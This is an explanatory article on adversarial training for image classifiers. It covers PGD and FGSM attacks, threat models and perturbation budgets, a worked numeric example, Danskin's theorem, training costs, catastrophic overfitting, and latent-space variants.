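# Projected gradient descent adversarial training and its latent-space variants: what the defender must know and what it must change

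## What is an adversarial example, and what can an attacker know?

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning models harder to fool. The developer alters training inputs so that the model fails on them, then trains the model to answer them correctly. The method comes from research on image classifiers, where changes too faint for a person to notice can make an accurate network mislabel a photograph. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates demonstrations of such attacks on spam filters to 2004 and on neural networks to 2013. It lists adversarial training as one of three kinds of defence that have proved resilient since.

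Standard adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to alter the pixels of each training image. Two later families of methods apply the changes elsewhere. One alters the short code from which a generative model produces an image, and the other alters the numbers that the network computes at its intermediate layers. All of these methods rely on gradients.

### The loss and its gradient

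A classifier is a function f with many adjustable numbers θ, called weights. Given an image x, it computes a probability for each possible class (cat, dog, ship), and the most probable class is its answer. Developers train it using a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong it is. The loss is small when the classifier gives the true label y a high probability and large when it does not. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the true label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

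The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights measures, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against the gradient.

An attacker can hold the weights fixed, treat the pixels as the variables, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change increases the loss. *Adversarial Examples*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides by Patterson, contrasts changing the weights to teach the network to label a picture "panda" with changing the pixels so that it answers "vulture".

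### An altered photograph

The best-known case also involves a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet collection of photographs, and computed

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so every pixel's value rises or falls by exactly ε. With ε set to 0.007, which matches the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, the original and altered pictures look the same. GoogLeNet classified the original as a panda with 58% confidence, by Patterson's figures, and the altered copy as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

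Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the same one-step method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. With a much larger ε of 0.25, it made a neural network misread 89.4% of the test digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of that type misread about 1% of unaltered digits.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" traces the large effect of small input changes to the weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network. If a sum has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, pushing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the sum by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though none of them moves by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so with ε = 0.007 and an assumed average weight of 0.01, the sum shifts by more than 10. The attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction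 of each push so that their effects add up. Random noise of the same size does far less because its upward and downward pushes mostly cancel.

An adversarial example is an input altered within stated limits so that a model gets it wrong although its true label has not changed. If someone paints over the panda until it really is a picture of a gibbon, a classifier that answers "gibbon" has made no mistake. An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one. The formula above is untargeted because it pushes the image away from "panda" without aiming for "gibbon" or any other class.

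Researchers still disagree about why trained networks have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed it to the nearly linear behaviour that the weighted sum illustrates. Another influential explanation is that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but have little to do with what people see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that the main cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The features then overlap, and an attacker can combine many slight overlaps into one large error. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that superposition is enough to produce adversarial examples but not necessary for them, so the older explanations may also be right.

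### How large an alteration

To make "within stated limits" precise, researchers usually measure the perturbation δ = x′ − x with a norm, a formula that turns the list of changes into a single size, and cap that size at a perturbation budget, ε. The two most common norms are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

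The most familiar budget is an L∞ limit of 8/255, which *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives as its example of the simple threat models of the field's early years. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and developers commonly divide by 255 so that the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each colour value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker may change every pixel by this much at once.

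The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make to an image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the perturbation has an L2 size of about 1.74. An L2 limit of 1.74 would also let the attacker turn a single pixel from black to white and leave the rest of the image alone, but an L∞ limit of 8/255 would not, because it caps the change to each value.

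Budgets also vary with the data. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 0.3, or about 76/255, for MNIST. A change that large would be glaring in a photograph, but MNIST pixels are close to black or white. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their similar budget of 0.25 by arguing that people can still read the digits easily.

A norm is not a very good stand-in for "the true label has not changed". *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that a malware writer does not care how many bytes change, provided that the program still does its damage and the detector misses it. The paper still uses norm budgets because they are precise enough to test against, and because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, although a model that withstands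 them may still fail under those attacks.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a stated attack, so it depends on the attack used. Finding the worst possible alteration within the budget is usually intractable, so evaluators use the best search they have, and a stronger search can only lower the measured robust accuracy.

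### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker may do, including the budget, and what the attacker knows about the model. A claim of robustness means little without both. If a defence's designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses L∞ changes of 0.1 may reveal something useful about the defence's limits, but, as Carlini and colleagues insist, it does not refute the claim.

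A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute ∇ₓL directly, as in the panda case. Few real attackers have this access. Evaluators assume it mainly to test the worst case, since a defence that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against attackers who know less.

An attacker may lack the target's weights but have a similar model. This attacker can use the substitute's gradients to compute adversarial examples, then try them on the target. Such transfer attacks work surprisingly often. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits on one network and fed them to another, the second network misread 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% when the attack used its own gradients. Transfer works much better when the networks are similar. In small synthetic networks, Stevinson and colleagues saw its success rate rise from 5% to 98% as the networks came to arrange their internal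 features in the same way. *SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), which sorts published image attacks by what each one assumes, confirms that information about the target model is very useful to an attacker, but also suggests that transfer may be easier than the field has supposed.

An attacker with neither the model's weights nor a substitute model can still send it inputs and observe its outputs. If the model returns confidence scores, the attacker can alter an image slightly and estimate the gradient from the change in scores. If it returns only the label, the attacker can trace the boundary where the label changes. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

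The names for these levels vary more than the levels themselves. NIST classifies query attacks as "black-box", whereas *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) reserves that term for transfer attacks and calls query attacks "gray-box". Checking what the attacker has access to is safer than relying on the label.

### Why the adaptive attacker is the hard case

An attacker can also know which defence is in use and design an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack. Adaptive attacks have broken many proposed defences that looked strong against standard attacks.

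Gradient masking can make a defence look more robust than it is. It occurs when a defence leaves the loss almost flat around each input, or so jagged that the gradient no longer points in a useful direction. A gradient-based attack such as PGD then fails to find adversarial examples that still exist, so the measured robust accuracy is misleadingly high. An attacker who knows about the masking can switch to a loss function whose gradient is still useful, or estimate the direction by querying the model. NIST cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who got past 13 published defences with adaptive attacks of this kind.

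Carlini and colleagues argue that a defense should not depend on keeping its method secret. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the whole design. The defender may still withhold something small and replaceable, as a cryptographer withholds a key. An example is a set of random numbers that the system draws anew for each input.

An adaptive attacker is hard to defend against because the defender must commit to a defence first, and the attacker can study it before choosing an attack. To be sure of the defence, the defender would have to show that no attack within the threat model works, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Testing against existing attacks cannot show that. Rando and colleagues consider even the "toy" problem of small norm-bounded perturbations largely unsolved after a decade of work.

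### Three places to perturb

The defender chooses where to apply the perturbation during training, and this need not be somewhere a real attacker can reach.

- At the input. The developer trains the model on x + δ, with the size of δ at most ε. PGD adversarial training does this.
- In the latent code of a separate generator. A generative model G turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image. The developer finds the code for a training image, shifts it by some ζ of size at most η, and trains the classifier on the decoded picture G(z + ζ). Many pixels may change a great deal.
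- In the hidden activations of the model itself, the numbers it computes at an intermediate layer. If f₁ stands for the layers up to that point and f₂ for the rest, the developer trains the model to give the right output from f₂(f₁(x) + δ). No altered image exists at any stage.

Papers use "latent" for both a generative model's codes and a classifier's hidden activations. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) used the name "Latent Adversarial Training" in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* for a method that works on a classifier's hidden layers. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) describes "latent attacks" on the codes of a normalizing flow, a generative model that maps images to codes and back. Latent Adversarial Training, or LAT, now usually refers to methods that work on hidden activations, so training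 on images decoded from perturbed codes is better called on-manifold adversarial training.

Only the generator version aims to keep the altered inputs on the data manifold, the low-dimensional set that real data occupy among all possible inputs. When hidden activations are perturbed instead, there may be no real input that would produce them. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) clips the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed ones in the same batch, which limits how extreme the values get but does not ensure that any real image or text could produce that combination of values. The training is meant to improve the model's behavior on ordinary inputs that nobody thought to train on, not to defend against an attacker who can change its activations.

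## How does PGD adversarial training make its examples, and how many?

Most input-space adversarial training follows a recipe from 2017. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the developer's aim as a single optimisation problem:

min_θ E [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the size of δ is at most ε.

E stands for the average over the data. The inner maximum describes an attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimum describes training, which searches for weights that keep even that highest loss low. The statistician Abraham Wald was publishing on min-max problems of this kind by 1939.

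If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify it. But PGD only searches for that maximum, and the highest loss it finds may be lower than the true one, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee that no such perturbation exists.

### The algorithm

For each batch of training images, the developer's program does the following.

1. Pick a random starting point x⁰ for each image, with every pixel value within ε of the original.
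2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the current point, using the model's current weights.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project: wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the program has taken K steps.
6. Compute the loss on the final altered images, with the original labels, and update the weights to lower it.

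In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ),

where Π is the projection. The method is really gradient ascent on the loss. It has the name "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 colour levels each, with ε = 8 levels. Seven steps cover 14 levels, so a pixel value can reach either end of its 16-level range from about three-quarters of the possible starting points. For MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. They ran PGD only once per image in each batch, because the next pass through the data would draw a new random start anyway.

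The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, so this search could stop well below the highest one. To check, the same team ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images per dataset. The peaks it reached were far apart but nearly the same height, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that a narrow, much higher peak could still exist, but it would be hard to find using gradients.

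### A worked example

A model with two inputs is small enough to attack by hand. Suppose its score is w·x + b, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.6, and it predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. The input x = (0.5, 0.2) belongs to the positive class. Its score is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the model classifies it correctly.

The attack raises the loss here by lowering the score. The first weight is positive and the second negative, so the attack decreases the first input and increases the second. This example uses ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, and starts from x itself to keep the arithmetic simple.

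| Step | Point after the move | Point after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24) | (0.46, 0.24) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28) | (0.42, 0.28) | −0.04 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.32) | (0.40, 0.30) | −0.10 |

The model fails from the second step on. The third step puts both inputs 0.12 from where they began, so the projection pulls them back to a distance of 0.1. Further steps change nothing, because each one moves the example outside the allowed square and the projection returns it to the same corner.

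For a linear model, the lowest score within the budget is the original score minus ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here that is 0.2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1, which matches the table.

With the usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)) for a positive example, the loss is 0.598 at the original point and 0.744 at the altered one. One gradient step on the altered point, with a learning rate of 0.1, changes w to about (2.021, −0.984) and b to about −0.548. The lowest score an attacker can force rises from −0.1 to about −0.034. The model still misclassifies the altered point, but by a smaller margin, and a few more such updates would correct the error.

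### One step, and what the network learns from it

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda image misclassified as a gibbon, is PGD with a single step of size ε from the unaltered image. In the worked example, it goes straight to the corner (0.40, 0.30). Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model of this kind. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction within the budget, so PGD recomputes it after each small step, while FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image.

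Training on FGSM examples takes far less computation than training on PGD examples, but it can go wrong by making the classifier more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM images. It correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered photographs and between 86% and 89% of photographs altered by FGSM, so FGSM no longer worked as an attack on it.

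They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient, and its single step changes the image in a simple, predictable way. The network can learn to infer the label from that change and rely less on what the photograph shows. The effect disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label and pushes the image toward the class the network scores as least likely. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, whose results are more varied.

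Using the true label to make adversarial images may not fully explain label leaking. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the images were made without true labels, and treats it as a natural result of training on one-step examples. Mądry and colleagues emphasize that FGSM produces such a restricted set of examples that a network can fit those and little else. Their wide CIFAR-10 network, trained on FGSM examples with ε = 8, classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of PGD images. The problem fades when ε is small enough, because the loss is then close to linear within the budget and FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

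Kurakin and colleagues also tried multi-step examples in their ImageNet training but gained nothing from them. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) later credited the random starting point with making PGD a stronger attack than those earlier multi-step methods, and a better one to train against.

### Why the weight update ignores the attacker's reply

Once PGD has produced an altered image, the developer treats it as an ordinary training image. The update uses the gradient of the loss at x + δ, even though a different δ might be worst once the weights have changed. It isn't obvious that such an update lowers the worst-case loss.

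The usual justification is a theorem that John Danskin published in 1967. Write φ(θ) for the worst-case loss, max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y). Suppose that the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights and that a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum. Then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the loss at the worst example, taken with respect to the weights, equals the gradient of the worst-case loss. This is because the perturbation δ* already maximizes the loss, so readjusting it after a tiny change in the weights barely increases the loss.

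Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the loss has kinks where it has no gradient. PGD also finds local peaks, which need not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues replied that training almost never lands on a kink, and that a local peak is the maximum of some smaller region around it, so the update at least makes progress against the example PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) accepts that the theorem does not strictly apply and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

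A more serious objection is that when several adversarial examples tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them may raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with a counterexample to the corollary that the 2017 paper had drawn from Danskin's theorem.

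For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and c, both currently zero, and two perturbations of the same image tie for the highest loss. The first gives a loss of 1 + 2a + c and the second 1 − 2a + c. If PGD returns the first, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 moves a to −0.2 and c to −0.1. The first loss drops to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the worst-case loss has increased. Averaging the two gradients would have left a unchanged and lowered c, reducing both losses to 0.9.

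According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the remedy that Latorre and colleagues propose takes several adversarial examples and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients. On CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem is therefore better read as a motivation for PGD training than as a proof that it works. The practical case for PGD training is that the loss on PGD examples falls steadily during training.

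### Why the examples come from the current weights

The algorithm takes every gradient from the model being trained, so its examples are white-box. Making them requires only the training data, a limit on perturbation size and computing time, not samples of real attacks or a second model.

Examples computed on another network are a poor substitute for examples computed on the network being trained. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly when PGD computed the perturbations on an undefended copy, but 50.0% when PGD computed them on the network itself.

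The same goes for examples from an earlier stage of training. In the two-input model, the worst corner stayed where it was after the update, and it would move only if one of the weights changed sign. In a deep network, the worst perturbation shifts during training. Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, measured how quickly old examples become less effective. They trained a large CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD, then tested the finished network on examples computed from its weights at earlier epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The network classified examples from the first epochs about as well as unaltered images. Examples computed after the first cut in the learning rate, when the weights changed little, were much more damaging.

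This is why the algorithm makes new examples at every pass and discards them after use. Gupta and colleagues also concluded that if early examples have so little bearing on the final model, the developer can train on ordinary images at first and switch to adversarial ones later. This cut training time by a factor of up to 2.5, with comparable or better accuracy, but switching after the learning rate had dropped left the model less accurate. Kurakin and colleagues had seen something similar on ImageNet, where a delay of 10,000 updates did no clear harm but longer delays reduced accuracy on strongly perturbed images by up to 4%.

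### How many examples, and in what mixture

In each epoch, the standard method replaces every clean image with one adversarial example made from it, so the model never trains on the clean images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one epoch uses 50,000 adversarial examples. Making them with seven PGD steps each takes 350,000 per-image gradients, in addition to the 50,000 that ordinary training uses to update the weights.

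Gupta and colleagues timed training runs of 155 epochs with ten PGD steps per example. A run of that length on 50,000 photographs produces 7.75 million adversarial examples and requires 77.5 million attack gradients.

Other methods keep some clean images in the batch. Two ways of doing this are both called "half and half" but use different numbers of examples. Goodfellow and colleagues used every image twice, once clean and once altered, and weighted the two losses equally. Kurakin and colleagues replaced 16 of the 32 images in each batch with altered versions and left the other 16 clean. The table shows what each choice would require for one epoch of CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps.

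| Mixture | Adversarial examples | Clean examples | Attack gradients | Gradients for updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Every image replaced | 50,000 | 0 | 350,000 | 50,000 |
| Every image in both forms | 50,000 | 50,000 | 350,000 | 100,000 |
| Half of each batch replaced | 25,000 | 25,000 | 175,000 | 50,000 |

Besides the count, the developer chooses how much weight each kind of loss gets. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, put the main options into one formula:

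clean loss + β × (adversarial loss − clean loss).

With β = 1 only the adversarial loss remains, which is standard PGD training. With β = 1/2 training minimises the average of the clean and adversarial losses, and β = 0 gives ordinary training. For the two-input model above, where the losses were 0.598 and 0.744, β = 1/2 gives 0.671.

Pure replacement still limits the loss on clean images, because a perturbation of zero is within the budget. The true worst-case loss can therefore never be lower than the clean loss, so reducing the worst-case loss also lowers the maximum possible clean loss. But reducing the clean loss alone doesn't improve the objective. With a smaller β it does, so the objective can improve even when the worst-case loss rises, if the clean loss falls by enough.

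Kannan and colleagues chose the equal mixture for ImageNet because it performed better there than the literal min-max problem and helped preserve accuracy on clean images. Kurakin and colleagues gave clean images more weight in their ImageNet training. They weighted each adversarial image at 0.3 and each clean image at 1, so the adversarial half of the batch contributed about 23% of the total weight. They also drew a different ε at random for each image, because they found that a fixed ε made the network robust only to perturbations of that size.

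A variant called TRADES keeps the clean loss but multiplies β by the KL divergence instead of by the difference between the two losses. The KL divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities on the altered image differ from those on the clean one. This term penalises any change in the prediction, even when the prediction on the clean image was wrong.

Lowering β doesn't reduce computing time, because training with β = 0.1 still requires a full PGD attack on every image. To save time, the developer has to attack fewer images, take fewer steps or compute the gradients faster.

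### What the attack costs

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, about as much work as a weight update. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues therefore estimate that training with K PGD steps per weight update takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

Measured training times are somewhat lower than the rule suggests. On two V100 graphics processors, Gupta and colleagues needed 1.1 hours to train a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way and 6.8 hours with ten-step PGD. For a larger network, WideResNet-28x10, the times were 2.2 and 14.7 hours. PGD training therefore took about six to seven times as long, rather than the expected eleven, presumably because an attack step can skip some of the work of a training step, such as loading the data and computing gradients for the weights. The ImageNet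 run by Kannan and colleagues took much longer, about six days on 53 processors.

"Free" adversarial training gets the attack gradient from the backward pass that training already requires, which can produce the gradient for the pixels as well as the weights with little extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues use these gradients to update the perturbation and the weights at the same time. One such step makes a weak attack, so they repeat each batch m times in a row, improving the perturbation each time, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total work constant. Each new batch starts from the perturbation left over from the last one.

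With m = 8, a wide CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its accuracy under a 20-step attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. The method's perturbations are always slightly out of date because the weights change at the same time, but these results suggest that the lag does little harm.

A later comparison is less flattering. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty cheap methods and trained them all on the same network, a ResNet-18, for 100 epochs without extra data. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that needs no manual tuning. Some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs:

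| Method | Training time (seconds) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 50.5% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 44.3% |
| NuAT (one-step) | 2,937 | 50.1% |
| LIET (one-step) | 2,605 | 50.0% |
| FGSM | 1,996 | 37.3% |
| "Free" training | 1,979 | 44.3% |
| FGSM with random start | 1,902 | 43.1% |

"Free" training matches plain PGD here, as Shafahi and colleagues had found. But PGD gains six points when the developer keeps a running average of the weights across updates, and "free" training does not reach that level. The best one-step methods nearly reach it in about 40% of the training time. Two of them, NuAT and LIET, are much more complex than FGSM because they add terms or changes that keep the network's outputs stable around each image. NuAT also performs poorly on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, its robust accuracy was 14.4%, against 26.9% for PGD with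 weight averaging.

### The sudden failure of one-step training

One-step training has its own failure mode, called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through a run that seems to be going well, robustness to PGD drops to almost nothing within a few epochs, while robustness to FGSM rises sharply. The FGSM-trained network that scored 95.1% against FGSM and 0.0% against PGD is an example of the result. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines gradually.

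In 2020 Wong, Rice and Kolter reported that starting FGSM from a random point can prevent the collapse. *SORA* (2026) lists several families of later remedies, including larger random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and penalties on abnormal examples. FGSM with a random start still gave inconsistent results in Pan and Yao's benchmark, where its robust accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across three runs, compared with about 0.15 for PGD with weight averaging. The standard deviation for ELLE, another one-step method, was 25 points, which makes its average nearly meaningless.

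Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the collapse by saving a network's weights every few dozen batches during plain FGSM training. Accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next, and the saved weights showed that the drop happened within about 75 batches. Across a similar stretch of another run, accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%, and the direction of the FGSM perturbation went from closely matching that of PGD to being unrelated to it. FGSM had stopped finding adversarial examples, so the network was in effect training on clean images. Testing with a weak three-step version of PGD also failed to detect the collapse, with measured robust accuracy rising to 86%.

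Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes when the weights collapse, so gradient descent has little to push them back. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed about 70% or more of the robustness. Other recent accounts explain the failure by what the network has learned. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, a planted behaviour that a trigger sets off, because the network comes to rely on the pattern that the one-step attack leaves in the image. The 2025 work on cross-class features finds that the network loses features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible, and the backdoor comparison is close to the old explanation of label leaking.

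Pan proposes testing the network with ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch and resetting the weights to their running average if robustness has fallen more than eight points below its best. A one-step method that collapsed in two of four runs without this check collapsed in none of four with it, and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two for PGD training. By Pan's calculation, four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. In one run, raising it from eight points to ten delayed the reset by one epoch, and the final robust accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts along with the weights.

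The check takes little compute. Ten PGD steps on 1,000 held-out images require 10,000 gradients per epoch, compared with the 350,000 that seven-step training would use for attacks. But the check can miss failures. In one of Pan's runs, the PGD score on the held-out images stayed high while robustness on the test set disappeared.

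## What must the defender know about the attacker?

PGD adversarial training requires the developer to know which alterations the attacker can make. The developer must choose the kind of alteration (for instance, adding a number to each pixel value but not rotating the picture), the norm that measures it, and the budget ε. During training, the norm sets the direction of each PGD step, and the norm and budget together determine how the program projects a perturbation that exceeds the budget. With a budget of 1, a perturbation of (3, 4) becomes (1, 1) under the L∞ norm and (0.6, 0.8) under the L2 norm.

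The defender does not have to know which algorithm the attacker will use to search for a perturbation, or whether the attacker has the model's weights. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes each attack by a constraint on the altered image and assumes that the attacker finds the worst image the constraint allows. A defender has full knowledge if it trains on all the constraints that attackers will use, partial knowledge if it trains on only some of them, and no knowledge if it trains on none, for example if it prepares for faint noise and the attacker pastes a patch over part of the picture. Dai and colleagues consider partial knowledge the realistic case for image classifiers.

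### The first-order adversary

Ignoring the attacker's algorithm is safe only if a network that resists PGD also resists other algorithms. Mądry and colleagues argued that it does, in roughly these steps:

1. PGD runs from many random starting points end at peaks of similar loss, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.
2. Any other attack that relies on the gradient of the loss (a "first-order" attack) climbs the same landscape, so it should not find a much higher peak.
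3. If training has lowered the loss at the peaks that PGD finds, other first-order attacks should therefore fail too.
4. Nearly all practical optimisation of deep networks uses first-order methods, and an attacker without the weights has even less to work with. A network that resists PGD should therefore resist current attacks in general.

The evidence for step 1 is the experiment with 100,000 restarts on each of only ten images. The peaks it found were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations that led to them were nearly perpendicular.

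Step 2 is a conjecture. Mądry and colleagues compare it to the usual assumption in cryptography that an attacker can do only a feasible amount of computation. Step 2 assumes that the attacker can only follow gradients. The restarts could also have missed an isolated, much higher peak. If one starting point in ten million led to such a peak, 100,000 restarts would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

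Local maxima with similar loss can also differ in whether the network misclassifies the image. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network classified 93.2% of digits correctly under one run of 40-step PGD, 90.4% when the attacker could take the best of 20 runs, and 89.3% when those 20 runs had 100 steps each. A single PGD run therefore overstates robustness somewhat, even if the loss landscape is as regular as the argument requires.

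### How much the weights help an attacker

The same 2017 experiments tested one PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network against attackers with different knowledge of it. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its scores are well below those of recent networks, but the differences in its scores between attackers are still informative.

| What the attacker can compute gradients on | Attack | Robust accuracy |
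|---|---|---|
| The network itself | PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| The network itself | PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| An independently trained copy | PGD, 7 steps | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on unaltered images | PGD, 7 steps | 86.0% |

With seven steps, computing the attack on a separately trained copy instead of the real weights leaves the model's accuracy about 14 points higher. If the copy had no adversarial training, accuracy is another 22 points higher, and the attack hardly does anything. Transfer also depends on the attack. One using a loss function proposed by Carlini and Wagner was nearly as strong as PGD when computed on the real weights (46.8% accuracy), but much weaker when Mądry and colleagues computed it on the separately trained copy (78.7%).

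The defender used the same network against all these attackers and did not need to know which one it would face. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list other things a defender might try to keep secret, including the architecture, the training data and any random numbers the system uses. They think a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training algorithm and send queries. They also reject limits on the attacker's computing time. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the attack succeeds equally often on both.

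### Does it work only against the attack used in training?

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) proposes cleaning images with a generative model before classifying them. It objects that adversarial training does worse when the attacker uses an attack other than the one used in training. *Attack Agnostic Adversarial Defense via Visual Imperceptible Bound* (Chhabra, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) makes the stronger claim that adversarial training makes a model robust only to the attack it has seen.

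This is a fair description of one-step training, which can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. Samangouei and colleagues compared their method with the early version of adversarial training by Goodfellow and colleagues, not with PGD training. For PGD training, the answer depends on whether a "different attack" means a new algorithm that searches within the same budget or a kind of alteration that the training never covered.

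New attack algorithms have only modestly reduced the measured robustness of PGD-trained networks. In the 2017 tests, Carlini and Wagner's optimisation-based attack was slightly less effective than 20-step PGD, although Chhabra and colleagues name such attacks as a weakness of PGD training. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tried to break the method and could not refute its claims. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.0% to 44.0%.

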